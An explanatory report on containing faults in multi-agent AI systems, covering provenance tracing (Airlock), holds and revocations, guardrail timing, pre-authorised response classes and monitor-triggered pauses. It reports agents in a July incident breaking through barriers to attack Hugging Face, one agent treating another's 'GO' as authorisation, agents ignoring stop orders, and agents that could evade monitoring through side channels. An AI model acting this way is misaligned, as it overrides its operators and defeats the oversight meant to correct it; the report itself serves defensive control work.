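Software often saves the result of a passed check so that it doesn't have to repeat it. If the Checker runs as a LangGraph task, for instance, the saved results that guard against double payments also restore its old verdict. If the Checker had passed the list at 10:05 and the firm resumed the run at 10:30, the orchestrator would find the saved pass and release the large invoices without a new check.

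Comparing the version and epoch number each time the orchestrator uses a pass is safer than deleting every stored pass, because deletion works only if the operator finds all the copies. The comparison should happen immediately before the payment, because a pass that was valid when the Payer began preparing the payment may be invalid a minute later.

A human approval can become outdated too. OpenAI's developer guide describes how an application can store a run that is waiting for approval and continue it when the decision arrives. If a manager approved a payment at 10:03 and the application resumes the run at 10:20, the manager decided before the error was discovered, so the firm should ask the manager again.

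### Agents that start before the check ends

A guardrail is an automatic check of what an agent receives, produces or does with a tool. OpenAI's *Guardrails* describes two ways to run a guardrail on a user's input in the company's JavaScript software for building agents. By default, the check and the agent start at the same time, which reduces delay, but OpenAI warns that the agent may already have used tools by the time the check fails. Developers can change one setting so that the agent doesn't start until the check has passed.

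The wholesale firm let the Payer settle small invoices during the check, which is the same choice as OpenAI's default. The firm paid 12 suppliers a few minutes earlier as a result, but some of those payments may be ten times too high.

OpenAI's guide recommends waiting for the check where starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and running both at the same time where speed matters more. Often, the agent can do much of its work during the check without that risk. The Payer could match invoices to orders and fill in the payment forms while the Checker works, and wait only before sending anything to the bank. If the check failed, this would waste some computing time, but no money would have been sent.

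The position of a check matters as much as its timing. In OpenAI's software, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer. Both could miss an error that the Writer passes to the Payer in the middle of a chain. A check attached to a tool runs every time an agent uses that tool, so OpenAI recommends putting the check next to the tool that acts on the outside world. However, OpenAI says these checks don't cover some tools, including the built-in ones for controlling a computer, running system commands and editing files.

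When a guardrail fails, the software raises an error and halts the run. A tool already running on its own thread may keep running, as it can after a cancellation, although Khan did not test failed guardrails.

Other agents may also have used the list before the check ended. The helper, for example, has been planning next month's orders from it since before 10:06. A separate check may find that the plan adds up correctly without checking the prices in it. The plan should count as unchecked until the list behind it has passed. Enforcing this requires a record of which agent read which version of the list.

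### Should some checks be allowed to finish?

The operator knows about one wrong price, but the list may contain others. The Checker could find them in a few minutes, and stopping it would save very little. It can continue safely if its result goes only to the operator and can't release anything.

A passed check can also help the investigation by ruling out a possible source of the error. For example, if the firm's Checker confirmed that the suppliers' quotes were correct, the operator could look for the error in the Writer's copying. Zhan and colleagues ran 36 tests in which an alert showed only a bad later result, and software had to work out which earlier step had caused it. With one alert and no healthy outputs for comparison, the software could not separate the true source from other earlier steps in any of the 36 runs, because those steps all had the same evidence score. The tests don't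 show that finishing interrupted checks would have broken the ties, so this benefit is an inference.

The case against letting a check finish is strongest when the check can do harm. The July attack on Hugging Face came from agents taking a test, and allowing that test to finish would have let the attack continue. Even an ordinary checking agent may send e-mails to confirm a quote. It may also have read instructions that an attacker hid in the material it was checking, and then its verdict could mislead the operator. If the firm has cut off all model output, a Checker that runs on a model can't continue without an exception, which weakens the halt.

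A reasonable compromise is to let a check finish only if it reads data without changing anything, has no access to outside services, and is relevant to the incident. The Checker needs a new permission stamped 8 to do this, because its old one is no longer valid. Its verdict must keep the stamp 7 from when the check began. If the verdict were stamped 8 too, a late pass could release the large invoices. A deadline is also useful, because an operator who waits for a perfect list of errors may hold up healthy work for longer than the result justifies.

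## How can the agents that read a bad output be stopped without stopping the rest?

At 10:06 the Payer, the Mailer, the Checker and the helper are working from the wrong price list, but the Reporter is not. To stop only those four, an operator needs a record of what each agent read and controls that can block a single agent or a single kind of action. Zhan and colleagues built a system with both, Airlock, and described it in a November 2026 preprint.

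Airlock has two layers. The lower one, EdgeCitadel, runs the agents and limits what each may do. The upper one is a central controller that tracks how information spreads and decides what to block after an alert.

### Permissions that narrow down the tree

Each machine, or site, in EdgeCitadel runs a supervising program. Agents must go through this program to delegate a task, send a message or act on the outside world, and the program records each step in the site's log. Agents never hold device credentials. The program checks again for a block just before an external action goes out, much as SoundGate does.

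When one agent delegates a task to another, the new task may do only what its parent task may do and what the administrator's rules for the receiving agent also allow. If the orchestrator may pay invoices and send letters, and the administrator allows the Payer only to pay invoices, the Payer's task can pay them but can't send letters. A helper that the Payer then calls can't send letters either, even if its own rules allow it. Each task also has a lease, a deadline and a quota, and the site's program ends any task that exceeds any of them.

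*Bounded Agents* (2026), a separate proposal for securing delegation, formalizes this benefit. Every resource has a damage score between 0 and 1, every agent has a damage budget, and whatever a parent agent has already used counts against its child's budget. The damage an attacker can do through a captured agent therefore never increases further down the chain.

Narrow permissions don't stop the Payer from acting on the wrong price, though. It is allowed to pay invoices, so it stays within its permissions even when it pays ten times too much. The error reached it through a file shared by agents on different branches of the tree.

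An earlier version of EdgeCitadel (Zhan, Zhang and Haddadi, 2026, in *Poster*) could record such exchanges but not interrupt them. Agents delegated to one another directly, and a passive observer stored the traffic. Because the observer was outside the message path, it could crash without disturbing any agent, but it also could not hold a message back. The newer version lacks this independence because the site's program is in the path of every message.

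### Tracing the bad output

The controller combines the logs from all sites into a provenance graph. The graph contains pieces of work, such as one attempt by the Payer at its task, and pieces of data, such as one version of the price list. Arrows show influence, and there are three kinds:

- data: an agent received a file or a message;
- session: a later turn or task shares memory with an earlier one;
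- authority: one task created another.

Taint spreads along the data and session arrows. An item is tainted if it is an origin of the fault, or if it used another item after that item became tainted.

The time condition protects work that an agent sent out before it read the bad output. Suppose the Mailer read the price list at 10:03 and also sent the Reporter a warehouse address. The Reporter is clean if the Mailer sent the address at 10:01. If the Mailer sent it at 10:04, the Reporter counts as tainted, even though the address has nothing to do with prices, because EdgeCitadel assumes that an agent used everything it received unless the agent declares which inputs it used.

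This assumption can result in a lot of harmless work being marked as tainted. Zhan and colleagues used Airlock to monitor three commercial coding agents as they revised a document together. A lagging copy of the document store gave one agent an outdated version three times, and Airlock then marked 11 of the 22 entries on the agents' shared board as tainted. Airlock also marked an agent as newly tainted when it read a tainted text to correct it, so Airlock had to recalculate its response 23 times during the repair.

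### Six switches

The controller can request six kinds of block at each site. Three are holds, which it can lift, and three are permanent revocations.

| Switch | What it blocks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hold on a task | The task and everything waiting to leave it | Pause the Payer's batch |
| Hold on a task's output | Each new message or action, until the controller decides on it | Review every letter from the Mailer |
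| Hold on an event | One queued message or scheduled action | Keep back the Writer's further batch |
| Revocation of a task's permission | External actions by that task | Let the Payer calculate but not pay |
| Revocation of admission | Actions from one agent or credential at their destination | Have the payment gateway refuse the Payer |
| Revocation of a credential | Every action that relies on that credential | Cancel the key to the firm's bank account |

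Zhan and colleagues designed two responses around these switches. Full quarantine, the default, pauses every tainted task as soon as the trace reaches it, revokes its permission to take external actions, and permanently holds all tainted files and waiting actions. In the example, it would stop the four agents but not the Reporter. It needs no calculation beyond the trace, but it ends any useful work the four could still have done.

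The optimised cut lets tainted agents continue as long as nothing they do can reach a protected action. The operator decides beforehand which actions are protected. These would include payments and letters, but might not include a draft plan for next month.

To find the cut, the controller builds a second, smaller graph containing only running or waiting work and the next step that each agent's permissions would allow. It then looks for the least disruptive set of blocks that leaves no route from tainted work to a protected action. It counts a block only if the block will take effect in time, meaning that the expected delay at the site (0.4 seconds by default) plus an allowance of 0.05 seconds is shorter than the time until the action could happen.

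### A small cut by hand

Suppose the firm protects payments and letters. At 10:06 tainted work can reach them by four routes:

- the Payer pays the remaining small invoices;
- the Checker passes the list, and the orchestrator tells the Payer to pay the large ones;
- the Mailer sends its drafts;
- the helper gives its order plan to the Mailer, which writes to the suppliers.

The numbers below are invented. They show how many minutes of work unaffected by the bad output each block would interrupt. The agents' other work is as follows: the Payer reconciles yesterday's accounts, the Mailer sorts incoming post, and the helper computes a table for the Reporter.

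| Block | Routes it closes | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the Payer | Both payment routes | 20 | 0.4 s |
| Revoke the Payer's permission to pay | Both payment routes | 5 | 2 s |
| Pause the Mailer | Both letter routes | 15 | 0.4 s |
| Revoke the Mailer's permission to send letters | Both letter routes | 4 | 0.4 s |
| Pause the helper | The helper's route only | 8 | 0.4 s |
| Hold the helper's plan | The helper's route only | 1 | 0.4 s |

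If the delays are ignored, revoking the Payer's permission closes the payment routes with the smallest loss of healthy work, 5 units. Holding the helper's plan loses only 1 unit but leaves the Mailer free to send its own drafts. Revoking the Mailer's permission closes both letter routes with a loss of 4 units, and the plan then needs no block of its own. The two revocations together lose 9 units, the smallest loss that closes all the payment and letter routes. Full quarantine would lose 43 units by pausing the Payer, the Mailer and the helper. It would also pause the Checker, which has no healthy work to lose.

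Now suppose the next payment could leave in one second. Revoking the Payer's permission takes two seconds, perhaps because the service that checks permissions is on a distant machine, which is too late. Pausing the Payer takes only 0.45 seconds, including the allowance, so it would still work. The cut with the lowest total that takes effect in time is to pause the Payer and revoke the Mailer's permission, with a total of 24.

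With six blocks, the options can be compared by hand, but in general this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. It is hard when blocks overlap in irregular ways. Airlock's blocks are usually nested. For example, pausing the Payer closes every route that revoking its permission would close, and more. Zhan and colleagues prove that a standard calculation called maximum flow finds the exact answer for nested blocks, and in their tests it took about 0.03 milliseconds. For irregular cases, Airlock tries every combination of up to 12 exceptional blocks or uses a slower general solver.

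Choosing the least harmful cut depends on accurate estimates of how much healthy work each cut would destroy. Airlock based its estimates on the healthy work running at that moment, and they hardly predicted the actual loss, with a rank correlation of 0.13, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They treated revoking an idle agent's permission as almost harmless, even if the agent had tasks coming up. Including expected future work raised the correlation to 0.7, though only in a recalculation after the tests. A wrong estimate can waste healthy work, but it can't leave open a route to a protected action, because every cut has to close all such routes.

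### Fence, then prune

Agents keep working while the controller calculates which ones to block. Just before a block takes effect, the helper may hand its plan to an agent that wasn't in the graph, which makes the cut out of date. Liu and Wang (2003), in *Multiphase damage confinement system for databases*, described the same problem in hacked databases. If the system blocks only the records it has already identified as corrupted, the damage spreads while it looks for the others. Their system immediately blocks everything the intruder might have damaged, then checks what was actually damaged.

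The optimised cut works in a similar way:

1. The controller sends its first cut to the sites. If some block might land too late, it also holds everything that could leave the tainted tasks.
2. It labels every task that tainted work can still reach, and the sites hold any new action from a labelled task.
3. Each site confirms that its blocks are in force and reports how far its log had got at that moment.
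4. The controller reads every log up to that point, traces the taint again, and checks that no route to a protected action is open.
5. It calculates a new cut, puts any additional blocks in place, waits for their confirmation, and releases the holds that the new cut doesn't need.

In the example, the firm would pause the Payer first because no other block is fast enough to stop the next payment. Once the pause is in force, the two-second delay no longer matters. The controller can then revoke the Payer's permission to pay, wait for the confirmation, and lift the pause. The Payer returns to yesterday's accounts but can't pay anyone.

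The confirmation in step 3 isn't enough without the log reading in step 4, because a site may truthfully confirm a block that took effect just after the helper passed on its plan. The log shows who received the plan, so the controller can include the recipient in the new cut. For the same reason, an order to release a hold has to wait until its replacement blocks are in force.

The labels in step 2 cover actions that nobody had planned when the controller made the cut. Suppose the cut lets the helper's plan reach the Reporter, because the Reporter has nothing protected to do. The Reporter then reads the plan and decides to e-mail a supplier about it. If the Reporter already has a label, its site holds the e-mail. In a simplified simulation of the procedure, labelling only the tainted tasks, and not the clean ones they could still reach, led to leaks in 31 of 400 runs. With the full set of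 labels, there were none. Leaving out the second trace or the check before release also caused leaks.

Zhan and colleagues prove that no tainted work can trigger a protected action after step 4 succeeds, if every action is visible to the sites and the controller has the true origin. The proof doesn't cover the time between the alert and that point, which in the main tests was a median of 0.18 seconds and at most 0.55 seconds in nine out of ten runs. The 13th payment could still go through in that time.

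### Results in a real smart home

Zhan and colleagues report 1,832 runs on networked computers, 161 runs in a physical smart home and 24,266 simulations, but most individual comparisons have only 10 to 54 runs per method.

The smart-home runs are the most realistic because they used language models and real lamps. Agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar, and an assistant answered questions about the schedule. The researchers corrupted one booking, either where the planning agent read it or where one room's agent did. They repeated the test with five models, including GPT 6.1 sol and Opus 5.5, and with a mix of two models. Every model that read the false booking acted on it.

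After the alert, the agents wrongly switched lamps or posted announcements 135 times when there was no response, and never when Airlock used either of its responses. The home's own records support this result, since all 1,870 lamp changes matched an action in Airlock's logs and none of the 704 lamp commands on hold reached a lamp.

When the false booking came from the planning agent, full quarantine stopped the assistant, so it answered none of its six questions. The optimised cut blocked only the protected actions, and the assistant answered five of the six correctly. The lobby's agent, which never read the calendar, kept working under both responses.

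An assistant that stays available can also spread the error. In the scripted smart-home service, where users' answers weren't protected, the optimised cut blocked every wrong lamp command but let through about 33 tainted answers per run after a late alert, while full quarantine let none through. If people might act on the answers, the operator should protect them too.

### Comparison with Agent2Agent and LangGraph

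The next tests compared Airlock with the stop functions of Agent2Agent and LangGraph. Scripted agents ran the same workflows with the same planted faults under each system. A run counts as clean if no tainted work triggered a protected action after the alert. The last column gives the median share of at-risk healthy work that finished without anyone having to repeat it.

| Response | Clean runs | Healthy work kept |
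|---|---|---|
| Agent2Agent: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| Agent2Agent: block its output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| Agent2Agent: cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph: block the fault and resume | 6 of 18 | Median not given |
| LangGraph: cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph: return to an earlier checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock: full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
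| Airlock: optimised cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Returning to a checkpoint looks better if repeated tasks count as completed, since nearly all the healthy tasks eventually finished. But LangGraph repeated 111 tasks and 25 external actions in the process. For the wholesale firm, some of those repeated actions would be duplicate payments.

Airlock's bookkeeping slows each handover between agents, which took 165 to 836 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 50 under Agent2Agent. Whole workflows took between 8.5% less and 8.5% more time than under Agent2Agent, because the agents spent most of their time working rather than handing over tasks.

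### Defences that act only at the source

Many earlier defences look for the faulty agent and cut it off. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to spot compromised agents from the pattern of their messages. After each round of discussion, it stops the flagged agents from sending anything in the next round. In a group of 65 agents under attack, 12% gave wrong or malicious responses after three rounds with G-Safeguard, compared with 51% without it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents are already compromised by the time the network identifies the attacker.

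This limitation matters more when agents can act. Zhan and colleagues built a version of G-Safeguard for their own system. It cut off the faulty agent after the alert, but left only 12 of 54 runs clean. Blocking only the faulty agent's output left 3 clean, and stopping its whole team left 15. The two studies are consistent because an attacker in a discussion has to keep repeating a false claim, so silencing it gives the others a chance to recover, whereas agents need to read the wrong price list only once for the damage to occur.

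The comparison is less fair to two other defences. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou and Wang, 2025) looks for unusual agents and unusual links between agents, while the version in the Airlock tests stopped a fixed team. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that screens messages before any agent reads them. The software splits each message into single claims, compares these with claims it has already confirmed, and returns contradictory ones to the sender. It kept the planted error out of the final result in 89% to 94% of runs, depending on how strictly it checked. The Airlock tests reduced this defence to blocking the source after the alert, so they don't measure how well the screening works.

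Xie and colleagues also tested their software with blocking turned off. It still detected false claims, but the messages containing them got through, and it kept the error out of only 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

Blocking a bad output at its source can be the best response if it happens early enough. In the scripted smart-home service, when the alert came before the assistant had read the bad schedule, blocking the schedule prevented every wrong lamp command, and the assistant answered all 45 questions correctly. Both of Airlock's responses also protected the lamps, but they usually came just after the assistant had read the schedule, and the assistant averaged only 9 correct answers. In the price list example, an operator who notices the error at 10:00 should first lock the file.

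### How much does the optimisation add?

The record of who read what seems to account for most of Airlock's success. In the 54 runs used to compare defences, Zhan and colleagues tried a simpler response that held only tainted files and actions and paused no agents. All 54 runs were clean, and the response kept a median of 94% of the healthy work. It needed 7 control messages per run, compared with 26.5 for the optimised cut. The researchers had predicted before the tests that the optimised cut would contain more faults, but they report that it didn't.

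The optimised cut also had no clear advantage over full quarantine in ordinary workflows. It kept 4.3 percentage points more healthy work on average, a difference that could easily be chance. In ten runs where tainted agents constantly started new tasks and took undeclared actions, the optimised cut kept all the healthy work and full quarantine kept 54%. But those ten runs used a single workflow, and in 1,860 simulated runs with similar spread, the optimised cut kept slightly less work than full quarantine.

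In one test with an artificial four-second delay on every block, a version of the cut that ignored deadlines let a harmful action through in 1 of 12 runs. The normal version, which counts only blocks that land in time, let none through but took about six seconds to confirm that the fault was contained.

For the wholesale firm, then, full quarantine is the sensible default. The optimised cut is worth its complexity mainly if an agent such as the Mailer does other work that the firm can't interrupt.

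### Agents that try to get around it

Zhan and colleagues cite the July attack on Hugging Face as an example of the problem, but they designed Airlock for agents that make mistakes or follow planted instructions, not for agents that try to evade it. Its guarantees hold only for messages and actions that pass through the sites' programs. If agents found a channel that bypasses these programs, like the message board in July, the provenance graph would have no arrow for it, and Airlock would classify agents that read from that channel as clean.

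Even with honest agents, recording influence is harder than recording files. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) notes that conventional tracking follows data through a program, while a language model may paraphrase what it reads, let it influence a decision without repeating it, or use it from memory in a much later session. Airlock treats every delivered input as used, so it doesn't have to recognise paraphrases. This works only if the log shows every delivery and every shared memory, and it produces the kind of excess taint that appeared in the coding test.

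### An unknown origin

In the main tests, the alert always identified the true source of the fault. But an operator often knows only that something downstream looks wrong, such as a strange total on one invoice. In the 36 test runs with only this kind of alert, Airlock couldn't identify the true source and started from the item in the alert. The result was still clean in 27 runs. All nine failures came from a workflow in which a faulty plan had fed several branches. They failed because Airlock contained only the branch with the visible symptom.

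A cautious operator could treat every earlier step on the path as a possible origin, which would cover the other branches but also stop more healthy work until someone finds the real source. EdgeCitadel can raise some alerts itself, and detected 35 of 36 faults in which an agent exceeded its permissions or its lease. It wouldn't have detected the wrong price list, because the Writer had permission to write it.

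### Memory that nobody has repaired

Blocking the Payer's actions doesn't remove the wrong price from its memory. In all 55 late-alert runs of the scripted smart-home service, the assistant had already taken in the bad schedule, and it gave no correct answers afterwards, whichever response was used. An operator who lifts the blocks without repairing the memory may therefore restart the incident.

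*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair that also uses a record of what influenced what. It deletes the faulty memory, sets aside later memories that still contain the wrong fact, keeps conclusions that have independent support, and repeats only the steps needed for a correct answer. In 150 constructed cases, it corrected the immediate answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, which let a language model judge what to repair. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the fault came back in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the alternative.

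For the Payer, a recurrence rate of one in four would be far too high. The repair also requires someone to identify the faulty memories first, and it can't undo a payment. If the Payer's task is short, restarting it with the corrected list is probably safer than repairing it, provided the firm first checks which invoices the bank has already paid.

### Too many agents for one controller

Airlock failed its largest test, the overload test with 63 agents. Zhan and colleagues spread the agents over 16, 32 and 63 simulated sites, all on two computers, and the only clean run was at 16 sites:

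| Sites | Runs | Clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 32 | 10 | 0 |
| 63 | 6 | 0 |

The controller calculated quickly, usually making its first decision within half a second of the alert, but a single program had to read the logs from every site, and it fell behind. The preprint gives conflicting figures for the delay at 16 sites, but all of them exceed 25 seconds. The controller was therefore deciding where to cut using outdated information about which agents had read what.

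The simulations had predicted that every run with 32 sites would be clean, because the simulated controller had immediate access to all logs. The 24,266 simulated runs are therefore poor evidence of how Airlock would perform in a large system.

Zhan and colleagues put the present limit at about ten agents on three machines. They suggest dividing the log reading among several programs but haven't tested this. The July attack involved about 700 agents. At that scale, an operator would first need a block that doesn't depend on an up-to-date record, such as closing the gateway for all payments. The operator could then use the provenance graph to decide which agents to let through again.

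## Which responses should be authorised in advance, and who may trigger them?

The Payer settled 12 invoices in the few minutes before 10:06, and at that pace it will finish the other 18 before 10:15. If the operator who notices the error has to find a manager authorised to stop payments, and the manager wants to know what went wrong before deciding, the Payer will have finished the batch by the time they agree.

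The firm can avoid this by deciding before any incident which measures to take, what evidence justifies them, and who may order them. A response class is a type of emergency measure for which an organisation has settled these points in advance. At 10:06 the operator then only has to judge whether the facts fit the class.

OpenAI seems to have lacked such an arrangement in the summer of 2026. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic member of the US Congress, complained that the company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July and that evaluations continued both times. This is slightly unfair about July, when OpenAI briefly paused some evaluations. But no alert appears to have required anyone to stop the runs on either date.

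### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Since August 2026 the most serious alerts at OpenAI have started a countdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the sequence:

1. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the word or part of a word that it produces at each step.
2. They pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole course of events.
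3. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If the teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The rule changes what happens when responders are unsure. On 27 June, the on-call staff traced a network scan to a real run and advised that it could continue. Under the new rule, they could have let it continue only if they showed that the alert was false. The alert was correct, so they would probably have paused the run two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, if the monitor had given its highest rating to a network scan during a hacking test.

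Agents may keep running for up to an hour after OpenAI's monitoring picks up the activity, even if everyone meets their targets. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detection, and the teams' own 30 minutes to pause the agents starts only when they are paged.

The rule also depends on people to carry it out. The September training run took place about a month after OpenAI announced the rule, yet it continued for hours after its alert.

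OpenAI requires this monitoring when a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during trial-and-error training or evaluations. It requires monitoring of its newer Astra models whenever they use tools. It estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. A wholesale firm might prefer triggers that need less computing power, such as a limit on price changes.

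OpenAI's stated goal is a monitoring system with graded responses, including fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues. It has already automated a milder response. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model built for long tasks after it misbehaved during internal use, and added safeguards, including a monitor that can pause a session by itself. The user then reviews what happened and lets the model continue if the alarm was false.

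OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases of misbehaviour with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only ones the company judged to be of low severity. A replay of known misbehaviour can't show how often the monitor would interrupt good work. Still, an automatic pause is easier to justify than an automatic shutdown because the user can undo it with one decision.

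### Three response classes

The measures in the earlier sections fall into three classes: holding external actions, pausing agents, and terminating agents while revoking their credentials. The classes differ mainly in how hard the measures are to undo. The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA make a similar distinction in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which recommends mechanisms to "block, contain, or terminate agent activity". The scheme below combines their list with OpenAI's countdown, the holds in SoundGate and the switches in Airlock. None of these sources proposes the whole scheme, nobody has tested it, and its time limits are only examples.

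| | Hold external actions | Pause agents | Terminate agents and revoke credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An alert about an action or the data behind it; a monitor that stops working | Agents are working from a bad output, or can act without passing the gateway | An agent evades a hold or a pause, uses stolen credentials or copies itself |
| Required evidence | One plausible alert | A record that the agent read the bad output, or an alert that nobody can show to be false within 30 minutes | Two independent signs, at least one from a log the agents cannot alter |
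| Who or what may order it | Any monitor, checking agent or member of staff | An approved monitor or the operator on duty | The operator and a second person; a monitor alone only in listed severe cases |
| Time limit | A person must review it within 30 minutes | A person must review it within two hours | None, because it is permanent |
| Reversible? | Yes, at the cost of a delay | Mostly, but someone may have to reconcile interrupted steps | No; the work needs new agents and new credentials |
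| Condition for release | The alert was false, or the action passes a current check | The agent no longer holds the bad output, and its records match the outside world | Restart only after someone has found the cause and tested the monitors, logs and stop functions |

If nobody reviews a hold or pause by the deadline, it should stay in place and the alert should go to someone more senior. A hold that expired automatically would release a payment that nobody had checked.

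Requiring two people for a termination delays it, which does little damage if a hold or a pause already works but is dangerous if an agent has found a way round them, as the July agents had. The list of severe cases in which a monitor may act alone should therefore include events that almost never have an innocent explanation, such as an agent creating an administrator account.

Scope is a separate decision. Any measure can apply to one agent, all tainted agents or the whole system, and a mild measure may need a wide scope. For example, the operator can first close the payment gateway to all agents, then narrow the hold to the tainted ones. But terminating every agent could leave many payments half recorded, so the firm might reserve that order for its management.

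More people and programs should be able to stop work than to restart it, because a mistaken hold usually causes a delay, while a mistaken release can lose money. Even the Checker could be allowed to hold payments, but no agent should be able to lift a hold. In July, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reports that another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. A release order therefore has to come through a channel that agents cannot write to.

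Outsiders may be the first to notice a problem. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop its runs. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to set up channels for affected third parties to report incidents. A plausible report from a supplier or a bank should be enough to trigger a hold, but rarely anything harsher until the firm has checked the report.

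### The classes in the price list example

With these rules, the operator at the wholesale firm could act alone:

1. At 10:06 the operator holds all payments and letters, whichever agent they come from. The 13th payment may still go through, but the other 17 wait at the gateway.
2. Within the next minute, the provenance graph shows that the Payer, the Mailer, the Checker and the helper have used the list. The operator pauses those four and lets the Reporter continue.
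3. At 10:08 someone puts a corrected list in the store, and a fresh check of it begins.
4. The operator compares the ledger with the bank's records and finds out whether the 13th payment went through.
5. At 10:20 the new list passes. The firm restarts the Payer and the Mailer with clean memories and the corrected list.
6. The operator releases the payments first and the letters after reading one of them.

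Nothing here calls for termination as the third class defines it. The Writer made a mistake within its permissions, and the Payer followed its instructions. Termination would be needed if the Payer's program responded to the refused payments by trying another route to the bank. The operator would then have to revoke the program's credentials, even if the cause was a crude retry function with no intention behind it, because the money would still leave the firm.

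A narrower trigger could have done better than the operator. If the firm had decided in advance to hold any payment whose unit price had more than doubled since the previous list, the gateway would have stopped only the invoices from the supplier with the wrong price, starting in the first minute, and the Payer could have settled the rest. Such a rule is easy to implement and needs no AI model, but it works only for errors that somebody has anticipated.

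### Stop categories for machines

Engineers settled a similar question for industrial machinery long ago. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories:

- **Category 0:** the power to the moving parts is cut immediately, and they come to rest uncontrolled.
- **Category 1:** the machine brakes under control with its power on, and the power is cut once it has stopped.
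- **Category 2:** the machine stops under control and its power stays on.

Killing an agent outright resembles category 0. Killing the Payer only after it has recorded its current payment resembles category 1. Pausing an agent resembles category 2, because the agent keeps its memory and credentials. Holding external actions has no close counterpart, though it is a little like letting a motor run with the tool disengaged.

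The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. For agents, milder measures are usually a better first response, because an agent calculating behind a closed gateway can't injure anyone, whereas a machine with its power on may start moving. The stricter rule suits agents better once one has shown that it can get past the gateway, because a paused agent with working credentials is then too much like a stopped machine with its power still on.

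Two features of machine safety also suit multi-agent AI systems. Designers choose the stop category in a risk assessment, so the worker who presses the button doesn't have to choose during an emergency. And resetting an emergency stop must not start the machine, only permit someone to start it. If the firm follows the same principle, lifting the hold on payments will not automatically send the queued ones.

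### Rules written in advance for a single agent

In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) tested whether agents can carry out emergency responses written in advance. Each rule specifies, in ordinary language, the tool that triggers it, a condition to check and a remedy. One rule applies whenever an agent runs Python code. If a copy of a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected folder, the agent must delete it and confirm that no other sensitive file is exposed there.

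The agent checks the relevant rules after each step. If a condition is met, it carries out the remedy and ends its task. It then writes a new rule that blocks similar plans in future.

The researchers gave risky tasks to three kinds of agent, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5. Added up across the types of risk, the results were as follows:

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Remedied | Average time to detect | Average time to remedy |
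|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 567 | 542 | 122 of the 122 that had a possible remedy | 6.9 s | 10.5 s |
| Acts in a simulated household | 143 | 143 | 134 | 8.6 s | 22.2 s |
| Uses a web browser | 47 | 44 | 43 | 11.7 s | 25.9 s |

Detection and remedy together took between 17 and 38 seconds on average, far less than a human review would. When the researchers removed the written remedies and let the agents improvise, the agents repaired the damage less often and less efficiently. This is direct evidence for deciding on a response before an incident, at least for single agents.

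But even a fast response often comes too late. For the agent that wrote code, Xiao and colleagues classed 18 of 25 types of risk as causing irreversible damage, such as posting a sensitive file online or deleting one. Those types accounted for 445 of the 567 incidents. Some of them involved only faulty code, which a person could still correct, so the share of irreversible damage is probably lower. Still, a payment, like posting a file, can't be undone, and only a hold before the commit point can prevent it.

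Xiao and colleagues' explanation for the missed detections is also weak. They attribute the misses to cases in which the agent never produced the intended risky behaviour, but they had defined their incident count to exclude such cases.

A larger problem for an emergency halt is that the agent that caused the incident also judges and repairs it. This may work after an accidental error, but an agent that ignores a stop order, as many did in Munirathinam's tests, may well ignore a rule too. Xiao and colleagues accept that reliability can fall on complex tasks, and suggest that agents pass uncertain cases to a person. They also tested only single agents. The rule on sensitive files removes the copy but doesn't identify a second agent that has already read it.

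GPT-5 could write usable rules after seeing a few examples. Detection rates with these rules ranged from 85% to 96%, depending on the kind of agent. Some of the rules called for impossible remedies, such as restoring a deleted file. An organisation can therefore let a model draft its emergency rules, but a person should check them before an emergency occurs.

### Automatic breakers and authorised escalation

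A framework from May 2026 deals with much larger emergencies. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly. The right response depends on whether the cause is an accident or an adversary:

- Accidents, such as agents reacting to one another faster than people can follow, call for circuit breakers. These act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices plunge.
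- An AI system that deliberately works against human control calls for escalation. People authorise each step, at higher levels as the steps become more severe, and keep it in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

Gruetzemacher also grades the measures by the damage they do. Class 0 measures stay within a single data centre. Class 1 measures restrict important infrastructure, for example by shutting down cloud regions or parts of a network. Class 2 measures shut down power or production on a large scale and could harm billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher generally advises against automating Class 2 measures, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe. Everything the wholesale firm might do falls within Class 0.

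In the first minutes, responders rarely know enough about the cause to tell an accident from an adversary. The July agents began by looking for answers to a test and went on to break through one barrier after another. It seems safer to begin with an automatic, reversible hold, as for an accident, and to release it only after verification, as for an adversary.

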